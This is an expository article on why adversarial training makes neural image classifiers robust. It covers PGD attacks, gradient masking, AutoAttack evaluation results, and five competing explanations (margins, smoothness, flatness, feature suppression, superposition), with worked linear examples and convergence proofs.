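# Why adversarial training makes neural networks robust: the competing explanations and the evidence

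## Adversarial training and what about it needs explaining

Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks harder to fool. A network that classifies photographs accurately will usually fail on slightly altered copies of them, even when the alterations are too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known this since 2013 and have proposed many defences, most of which failed against careful attacks. Adversarial training, which feeds the network such altered images throughout its training, is the main exception. Why it works is still in dispute. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, called the existing explanations "limited and far from being widely accepted", and Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, still counted the mechanism among the open problems.

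The networks in question are mostly image classifiers. A network takes in an image as a list of numbers $x$ and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The logits depend on the network's weights $\theta$, typically millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which uses a formula called softmax to turn the logits into probabilities and equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss over the training images small, which does not directly constrain what the network does a short distance away from each image.

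An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, to make the network misclassify it. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured in a specified norm, which defines the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A threat model specifies the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the network or develop the attack on a different one.

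Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes (such as frog, ship and truck), with a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every number by up to 8. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially, then attacked each network at several budgets. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack.

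| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 49.12% |

Changing pixel values by up to two levels out of 255 is enough to destroy the ordinary network's accuracy. The adversarially trained network is about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, but nearly half its predictions stay the same when the changes can be as large as eight levels.

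### One round of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses. They replaced the ordinary average loss with a worst-case one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can produce, and the attacker searches for the change that produces it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and training looks for the weights that minimize the average. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted attack on that image can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

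Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Their CIFAR-10 recipe had a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. The attack begins at a random point inside the budget, with every pixel value shifted by some amount between −8 and +8. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed, and moves each pixel value two levels up or down, whichever direction raises the loss. Some values may now lie more than eight levels from the original, and the projection pulls those back to the limit. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$,

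$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The step uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change in each pixel value separately. Over a short distance, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, across all pixel values, of each gradient entry times the change in that value. If no value may move by more than $\alpha$, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The small effects of all 3,072 values then add up to $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is the gradient itself, rescaled.

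After seven steps the attack stops, and the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked image and its original label. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The next time that image comes round, the attack starts afresh against the new weights, so the network never faces a fixed set of adversarial examples that it could memorise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. An attack that takes a single large step needs less computation, but networks trained that way can lose all their robustness to PGD.

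The weight update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though that perturbation depends on the weights, so the update needs justification. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, provides it for smooth functions, where the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds in practice, because real networks' functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the end points lay far apart. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

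### Why researchers take the robustness to be real

Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack. Accuracy under attack can overstate robustness, because an attack may fail even when there is an adversarial example within the budget. When it fails because of misleading gradients, rather than because no such example exists, the problem is called gradient masking.

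The scale of the logits alone can cause masking. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the predicted class is now so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with almost exactly this defect. Its accuracy was 79.67% against a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% once they added other attacks.

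The problem turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masking built into their design. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The two that did not rely on masking were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a variant of adversarial training, which kept 15% at about half the perturbation budget.

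Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, and even an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero. Where published numbers allow a check, adversarial training seems free of these symptoms. The network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 56.1% of test images under a one-step attack, 45.8% under a twenty-step attack, and 64.2% under attacks built on an independently trained copy. Doubling the budget to 16/255 cut the accuracy of the ResNet-18 in the table above from 49.12% to 11.97%. These results don't prove that masking is absent. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

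Croce and Hein tried to make the testing less dependent on the tester. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One network for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% robust accuracy to zero, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

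The defence lost only three points under attacks designed after it, some of which do not use gradients. This is about the best evidence of robustness one could hope for short of a proof. AutoAttack figures are still upper bounds on true robustness, and the attack in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) succeeded more often than AutoAttack in a test on 105 robust models.

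### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on submitted networks and also accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence, to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each. Its top network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. They adversarially trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images.

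The runner-up shows that masking is still a problem. Amini and colleagues took that same network, froze its weights and inserted an operator that flattens small deviations of each internal signal from its mean. Accuracy under AutoAttack was then 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the modified network as the most robust model. But the operator's gradient is zero where it flattens the signal, and Amini and colleagues acknowledged that it masks gradients, though they also reported gains under gradient-free attacks. An attack that used a differentiable approximation of the operator to compute gradients, a technique from Athalye and colleagues, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator.

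The leading entries are far from typical. Across the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison, robust accuracy at this budget averages 53.44%, and accuracy on unaltered images is about 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The right target is also below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would plateau near 90%. In their small human study, people also scored near 90% on attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its label.

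### What needs explaining

Adversarial training predictably lowers the loss on attacked training images, because that is the quantity it minimises. It is more surprising that the trained network also resists many attacks on images that were not in the training set. The attacker computes these test-time perturbations against the finished weights, often with an algorithm that was not used in training, yet the best networks still classify about three quarters of the perturbed images correctly.

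Fitting the training attacks well does not explain why a network is robust on new images. Amini and colleagues found that one leading network had 93.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but only 73.87% on its test images. Without an attack, the same network scored 99.15% and 93.27%, a much smaller gap. Wei and colleagues showed that, late in training, a network can keep improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Low training loss on attacks is therefore a poor guide to robustness on new inputs, and something else about the learned function must explain why robustness carries over to them.

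Researchers have proposed that adversarial training makes networks robust through wider margins, a smoother loss, flatter minima, the removal of fragile features or less interference between features. Adversarially trained networks tend to show several of these changes at once, so inspecting one cannot show which of them makes it robust. A more demanding test is to produce one of the changes by another method and see whether the network becomes robust. For example, a researcher could train a network only on unaltered images, with an added penalty that makes its loss vary less around each image. If that network withstands AutoAttack as well as an adversarially trained one, smoothness is a strong candidate for the cause of robustness. If it is just as smooth but still fails, smoothness may accompany robustness, or even be necessary for it, but is not sufficient. The answer also matters in practice,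 because adversarial training requires extra computation and reduces accuracy. Carletti and colleagues name robustness without adversarial training as a goal for research.

Why adversarial training works is a separate question from why adversarial examples exist, though the two are easy to confuse. The sum over 3,072 pixel values partly explains why the examples exist, because many tiny effects in the same direction add up to a large one. But it doesn't explain what adversarial training does about those effects. The training might shrink them, or it might leave them alone and increase the correct class's lead until the same sum no longer overturns it. Conversely, showing that adversarial training smooths the loss would not explain why ordinary training leaves it rough. Some hypotheses, including the one about fragile features, are meant to answer both questions, but each answer needs separate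 evidence. For example, an experiment showing that ordinary networks rely on patterns an attacker can reverse would not show that adversarial training works by ending that reliance.

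## The competing explanations and where their predictions differ

Each of the five proposed explanations concerns something different: a distance, a rate of change, the shape of the loss around the trained weights, a choice of features, or an overlap between features. In a linear classifier, three of these are the same thing, which partly explains why researchers have had trouble separating them. In deep networks these three can differ, and when they do, an experiment can tell them apart.

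### The five properties

The margin of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, write it as the length of the shortest successful perturbation:

$$d_\theta(x,y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the network misclassifies } x+\delta.$$

Ding and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues are among the main proponents of the margin explanation. The margin is an input's distance from the decision boundary, or zero if the network already gets the input wrong. All three groups train networks by directly pushing the boundary away from the training images. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) took apart and compared the methods of Elsayed and Xu's groups in *Does simple trump complex?*

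The margin explanation predicts that any method that widens the margins of the training images will also widen the margins of new images, and that nothing else about the network has to change. Without this claim about training, the explanation is close to a tautology. An image withstands every attack within the budget ε exactly when its margin is larger than ε, so true robust accuracy is the share of test images with margins above ε. Saying that adversarial training works by widening margins on test images therefore only restates that it works.

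A margin measured in logits is a different quantity. The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Rescaling the logits changes it but leaves the distance to the boundary where it was. To convert one into the other, one needs to know how fast the logits change as the input moves. If the logit margin $q(x)$ can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than $q(x)/L$ can succeed, a guarantee on which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds. Elsayed and colleagues used an estimate based on the gradient at the image itself. For the correct class $y$ and a rival class $y'$ with logits $z_y$ and $z_{y'}$,

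$$d \approx \frac{z_y(x) - z_{y'}(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_{y'}(x)\|_q}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the attacker's norm, which is the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) for an ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack. A network can increase its margin by raising the logit gap or by reducing the norm of the gradient.

One version of the smoothness explanation is that adversarial training works by lowering the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this to show that, for small $\epsilon$, training on an even mixture of clean and attacked images amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_q$ added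 to the loss. If that approximation held for attacks of realistic size, adversarial training would be a computationally demanding way of shrinking gradients.

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attribute the robustness to lower curvature of the loss. They measure curvature by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. When these eigenvalues are near zero, the gradient hardly changes as the input moves. Many networks are piecewise linear in their inputs, so the Hessian of their logits is exactly zero at almost every point. The researchers therefore compared gradients a small but finite distance apart. They derived bounds linking low curvature to robustness, and they also claim that the fall in curvature is "not a mere by-product" of adversarial training but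 the cause of the network's robustness.

A third measure of smoothness covers the whole region that the attacker can reach. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the largest error that a straight-line forecast makes anywhere within the budget, writing $\ell(x)$ for the loss at $x$:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\right|.$$

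No permitted perturbation can therefore change the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$, so an attacker needs either a steep gradient or a curved loss. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a milder version of $\gamma$ that averages the squared error over random perturbations. In thousands of dimensions, this average can easily miss a large error in the one direction an attacker would choose.

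Weight flatness holds the images fixed and moves the weights. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), $\rho(w)$ is the average loss on attacked images, and the measure of flatness is

$$\rho(w+v) - \rho(w), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for each layer } l,$$

where $v$ is the change of weights that does the most damage and γ is now a small constant limiting its size. The limit has to be relative to the size of each layer. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals and zero out negative ones, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every prediction the same. It would nevertheless alter the apparent flatness if $v$ had a fixed size. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) uses random changes of weights as well as worst-case ones.

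The flatness explanation covers two different claims. The first is that, among adversarially trained networks, those with a flatter loss on attacked images keep more of their robustness on new images. The second, bolder claim is that a flatter loss on unaltered images can itself make a network more robust. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) flattens that loss by computing each update at weights perturbed to raise it, without attacking any images. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) proposed SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training. Only the second claim competes with the other explanations of why adversarial training makes networks robust.

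The feature explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their definition, is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

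It is γ-robustly useful if some correlation is left after the attacker has done its worst to that feature:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful non-robust feature passes the usefulness test for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the robustness test for every γ ≥ 0. Ordinary training does not favor robust features over non-robust ones, since both lower the loss. In adversarial training, relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss on balance, because the attacker can perturb the input so that the feature predicts the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as preventing the network from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features.

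They concede that these definitions are looser than the intuition behind them. For example, a robust feature mixed with useless noise could formally count as useful and non-robust. Adversarial training may also discard features that aren't fragile. According to Wei and colleagues, a network first learns cross-class features, which several classes share, but relies on them less later in adversarial training, even though they help robustness on new images.

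Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look at how a network stores its features. They treat the activity $h$ of a layer as a sum of directions, one for each feature:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \vec f_i + \vec b,$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $\vec b$ is a constant offset. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If most features are inactive on most inputs, though, the network can store $k > n$ of them and put up with some overlap, which is superposition. Activating feature $i$ then produces a spurious signal of $a_i\,\vec f_i\cdot\vec f_j$ in feature $j$. In the small models where researchers can measure superposition exactly, the columns of the weight matrix $W$ are the feature directions, with lengths near 1 for features that the model has learned. The sum of the squared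 weights divided by $n$, $\|W\|_F^2/n$, therefore counts features per dimension.

On ordinary inputs the spurious signals are small, and a negative bias can cancel them, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose the direction for "whiskers" has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 100 other unit-length directions, and the attacker can raise any activation by 0.05. Raising "whiskers" directly adds 0.05 to its signal. Raising the other hundred adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, ten times as much. Gorton and Lewis think this interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that adversarial training makes the network minimise the worst-case interference, whereas ordinary training minimises the average.

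### The linear case

Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a classifier that computes a score $w\cdot x$ and predicts its sign. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is $\log(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x))$. As in a PGD step, the best ℓ∞ attack moves every input value as far as it may in the harmful direction, which here means $\delta_i = -\epsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. That lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ in all. The loss always rises as $y\,w\cdot x$ falls, so the worst-case loss is exactly

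$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(-\left(y\,w\cdot x - \epsilon\|w\|_1\right)\right)\right).$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived this expression in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which also introduced the one-step gradient attack. Adversarial training needs no inner search here and is ordinary training with $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ subtracted from the score.

We can interpret that subtraction in three ways. First, the attack reaches the boundary when ε equals $y\,w\cdot x/\|w\|_1$, which is the ℓ∞ margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes a linear classifier's robust radius as exactly a normalised margin. Second, $\|w\|_1$ is also the ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient, so the subtraction is a gradient penalty. Third, if we treat each input value as a feature, a positive weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i(y\,x_i - \epsilon)$ to the attacked score. On average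 this contribution is positive only if $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i] > \epsilon$, which is the condition for feature $i$ to be robustly useful, apart from the rescaling to unit variance. Adversarially training a linear classifier therefore cannot show which of the three explains its robustness, because all three describe the same term.

The term differs from the usual penalty on large weights, which adds $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. Adversarial training subtracts it inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that ordinary weight penalties overestimate what an attacker can do. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) adds that the difference is small for much of training. While the classifier still fits the data poorly, the loss is nearly linear in the score, so subtracting the term inside the logarithm has much the same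 effect as adding it to the loss.

Weight flatness and superposition don't appear in the formula, because the weights stay fixed and each feature has its own input coordinate.

### A worked example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a data set in which the choice between strong and weak features is easy to see. Each example has a label $y = \pm 1$ and one strong feature, also ±1, which equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 100, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.3y$ and variance 1.

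One weak feature predicts little, since its noise is more than three times as large as its signal. But the average of all 100 has mean $0.3y$ and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time and easily beats the strong feature.

If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.6, pushing each weak feature against the label shifts their average from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses this average falls to 0.13%. The strong feature shrinks from 1 to 0.4 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone still scores 95%. The classifiers' margins are consistent with these results. Both classifiers have weights whose absolute values sum to 1, so their typical ℓ∞ margins equal their typical scores, which are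 0.3 for the average of the weak features and 1 for the strong feature.

Fragility depends on the budget ε as well as on the feature. At ε = 0.1, the weak average is still right 97.7% of the time, and a defender should prefer it. The strong feature is better only when ε exceeds about 0.14.

With unlimited data, ordinary logistic training gives the strong feature a weight of 2.94 and each weak feature 0.6. A typical example on which the strong feature is right then has a score of 20.9 in favour of its label, and the attack at ε = 0.6 subtracts 37.8. Under adversarial training at that budget, each weak feature contributes $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$ per unit of weight on average, and its noise raises the average loss further because the loss is convex. Its best weight is therefore zero. The strong feature contributes $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ and keeps a positive weight. This change can correctly be described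 as suppressing fragile features, as widening the typical margin from about 0.33 to 1, or as lowering the gradient relative to the score.

In this example, one classifier withstands the attack and the other fails. Curvature cannot explain the difference, because both scores are linear and have a Hessian of zero. Superposition cannot explain it either, because the 100 weak features do not overlap.

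This example fits the flatness explanation poorly. The robust classifier puts a weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the others. Lowering each weak feature's weight by 1/30 cuts its accuracy on unattacked data from 95% to below 50%, and this change is only a third as long as the weight vector. No change of the same relative length can bring the accuracy of the classifier that averages the weak features below 99%, so by this measure the robust classifier is less flat.

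Weight perturbation can still push a model in the same direction as adversarial training, towards relying more on the strong feature. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, analysed nearly the same data and measured the weight on the strong feature relative to the total weight on the weak ones. With a budget ε below the weak features' mean η, adversarial training multiplies this ratio by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, and SAM with a small perturbation ε multiplies it by roughly $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$. For η = 0.3 and ε = 0.15, adversarial training doubles the ratio and SAM raises it by 1.5%. These effects are only loosely comparable, because inputs and weights have different units.

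### Where nonlinear networks separate the explanations

A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient can be small at an image and large a short distance away. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.2, the network errs once the loss reaches 0.69, and the slope in the worst direction is 0.1. If the loss rises linearly, the margin is 4.9. If the slope instead grows by 1 for each unit of distance, the margin is only 0.9, even though the loss and slope at the image are the same. A penalty on the gradient at the training images could therefore make those gradients as small as intended without removing the adversarial examples. A gradient-based attack might then miss these examples too, a case of gradient masking that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn about.

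They also present their view as the opposite of that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. I think much of this disagreement is about wording.

Goodfellow and colleagues worried about steep responses, in which thousands of small effects add up, and their remedy was a function that stays constant near the training points. Such a function has neither slope nor curvature there, so it would be consistent with both papers' explanations.

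When linearity is measured over the whole budget, the result changes again, and Qin and colleagues' γ separates the two classifiers sharply. Both scores are linear, but γ measures the linearity of the loss, which is a curved function of the score. If the weak average from the worked example is multiplied by 20, a typical score is 6 and the loss is 0.0025. The gradient predicts that an attack at ε = 0.6 will raise the loss by about 0.03, but the loss rises to 6. Scaled in the same way, the strong feature has an attacked score of 8 and a loss of 0.0003.

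Qin and colleagues go further and argue that a small γ, together with a small loss on the unaltered image, is enough for robustness. The loss can never be negative, so if it is small at the image and nearly linear across the budget, it cannot rise steeply in the direction of the attack, or it would fall below zero in the opposite direction. The attacked loss can then be at most $2(\ell(x)+\gamma)$. This bound makes local linearity a more convincing explanation than the gradient or the curvature at a point, but less of an alternative to the margin, because a network with a low enough loss and a small enough γ at an image must have a margin above ε there.

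Reducing the adversarial loss does not always increase the margin. If an image's margin is smaller than the training budget ε, an adversarial training update can reduce the loss at distance ε without moving the decision boundary away from the image, and may even bring it closer. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 training images during adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. Margins grew on average, some of them past 2.5, but 37.8% were still below 0.05 at the end. With their method, which sets a separate budget for each image, the figure was 20.4%. The average margin is therefore a poor measure of robustness, which depends on how many images have margins larger than the budget.

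A linear classifier can become less sensitive to a feature only by giving it less weight. A deep network can also pass a pattern through a threshold, so that it ignores small changes in the pattern but still responds to large ones. Such a network would have become robust while keeping the information, which would be evidence for smoothness and against suppression. Even successful suppression of non-robust features could leave some adversarial examples effective. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability may have other sources, and cite adversarial examples constructed by Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features.

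Adversarial training may reduce superposition by suppressing features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues from small models that adversarial training drops non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less interference. If so, reducing superposition by other means might not improve robustness much. In Gorton and Lewis's account, a network could keep all its features and rearrange their directions so that the overlaps do less harm. To distinguish these accounts, an experimenter would have to vary the number of non-robust features and the amount of superposition separately.

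The connection between flatness and input perturbations is exact in a single layer. Zhang and colleagues compare perturbing the input, $W(x+\delta)$, with perturbing the weights, $(W+V)x$. For any one image, the two are equal if $V = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|_2^2$, so a change of weights can imitate any attack on that image. But flatness concerns one change of weights applied to many images, while an attacker picks a new δ for each image, so a network can withstand every small shared change and still fail against perturbations tailored to each image. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that flatness implies robustness close to an input but not further away. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

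### What each explanation predicts

To test these differences, an experimenter can impose one property without attacking any training images, remove fragile features from the data and train in the ordinary way, or perturb the weights instead of the inputs. The table gives the predictions of each explanation in its strong form, in which the named property is what makes the network robust. Many of the predictions are conditional, so a rise in robust accuracy alone does little to distinguish the explanations. If SAM makes a network more robust, for example, a defender of the margin explanation can say that SAM must have widened the margins. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter must also measure how the other properties changed.

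| Explanation | Its property imposed alone | Fragile features removed from the data | Weights perturbed in place of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger margin | Robust up to the imposed distance, if the wider margins carry over to new images | Robust only if the boundary moves away from the images | Robust only if margins widen |
| Input smoothness | About as robust as after adversarial training, if the logit margin does not shrink | Robust only if the loss also varies less around each image | Robust only if the loss becomes smoother in the inputs |
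| Weight flatness (of the ordinary loss) | Robust without any attacked images | Little gain unless training also finds flatter minima | Large gain, growing with flatness |
| Feature suppression | Robust, even if the loss surface is otherwise unchanged | Robust after ordinary training | Gain only as far as the network shifts to robust features |
| Less interference in superposition | Robust, even if the network still uses fragile features | Gain only as far as fewer features mean less overlap | Gain only if overlaps shrink or do less harm |

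## What has been proved about margins and features

For a simple enough model, researchers can track how the weights change during training and prove how the trained classifier responds to every permitted perturbation. Unlike the results of robustness experiments, these proofs don't depend on how strong an attack the researchers tried. They do require strong assumptions, usually a linear classifier or a network with one hidden layer, and often synthetic data.

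### Margins on linearly separable data

The proofs about margins cover linear classifiers trained on data that at least one linear classifier classifies perfectly. Let $m$ be the largest distance that a linear decision boundary can keep from all the training points, and let the budget ε be smaller than $m$. Earlier work had shown that ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the classifier that attains $m$ in the ℓ2 norm. Ordinary training therefore ends up as robust to ℓ2 attacks on the training points as any linear classifier can be, but it may take a very long time. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, compared that time with the time adversarial training needs.

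Their slow case has a single training point, $x = (1, 0)$ with label +1. The best classifier puts all its weight on the first coordinate and has a margin of 1. Suppose training starts from the weights (0, 10) with a step size of 1. The point's second coordinate is zero, so ordinary training never changes the second weight and can widen the margin only by raising the first. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the first weight grows, so after $t$ steps this weight is about $\log t$. A margin of 0.9 requires a first weight of 20.6, which takes over 900 million steps. Adversarial training with ε = 0.9 and the same step size reaches that margin in 13 steps. The attack subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ from the score, so shrinking the useless second weight lowers the loss, and each update shrinks it.

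Charles and colleagues state too high a lower bound for this example. For a margin of 0.5, their formula gives 485 million steps, but a few hundred are enough. The number of steps does grow exponentially with the initial second weight, but the example depends on a bad choice of that weight. Ordinary training that started from weights of zero would find the best direction in its first step.

For adversarial training they prove an upper bound, and a simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Assume that no training point is longer than 1. Start from zero weights, and whenever an attack of size ε succeeds on a training point, add the attacked point, multiplied by its label, to the weights. Let $w^*$ be the classifier of length 1 with margin $m$. Even after the attack, the point lies at least $m-\epsilon$ on the correct side of the boundary of $w^*$, so each update raises $w\cdot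 w^*$ by at least $m-\epsilon$. An update happens only when the current weights get the attacked point wrong, so it adds at most $(1+\epsilon)^2$ to the squared length of $w$. After $T$ updates,

$$T(m-\epsilon) \;\le\; w\cdot w^* \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{T}\,(1+\epsilon),$$

and therefore $T \le \left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{m-\epsilon}\right)^2$. With $m = 0.5$ and ε = 0.4, there can be at most 196 updates, after which no permitted attack succeeds on any training point. For logistic regression the bound is also polynomial, in the number of training points and in $1/(m-\epsilon)$.

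The small gradient steps matter as much as the adversarial examples, because fitting every adversarial example perfectly does not guarantee a wide margin within a reasonable time. Charles and colleagues also consider a training procedure that, in each round, picks any linear classifier that fits all the training points and adversarial examples so far. With just two training points in $d$ dimensions, this procedure can keep choosing classifiers with small margins for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $d$. High-dimensional space has so many nearly perpendicular directions that the old adversarial examples don't rule out the next bad classifier.

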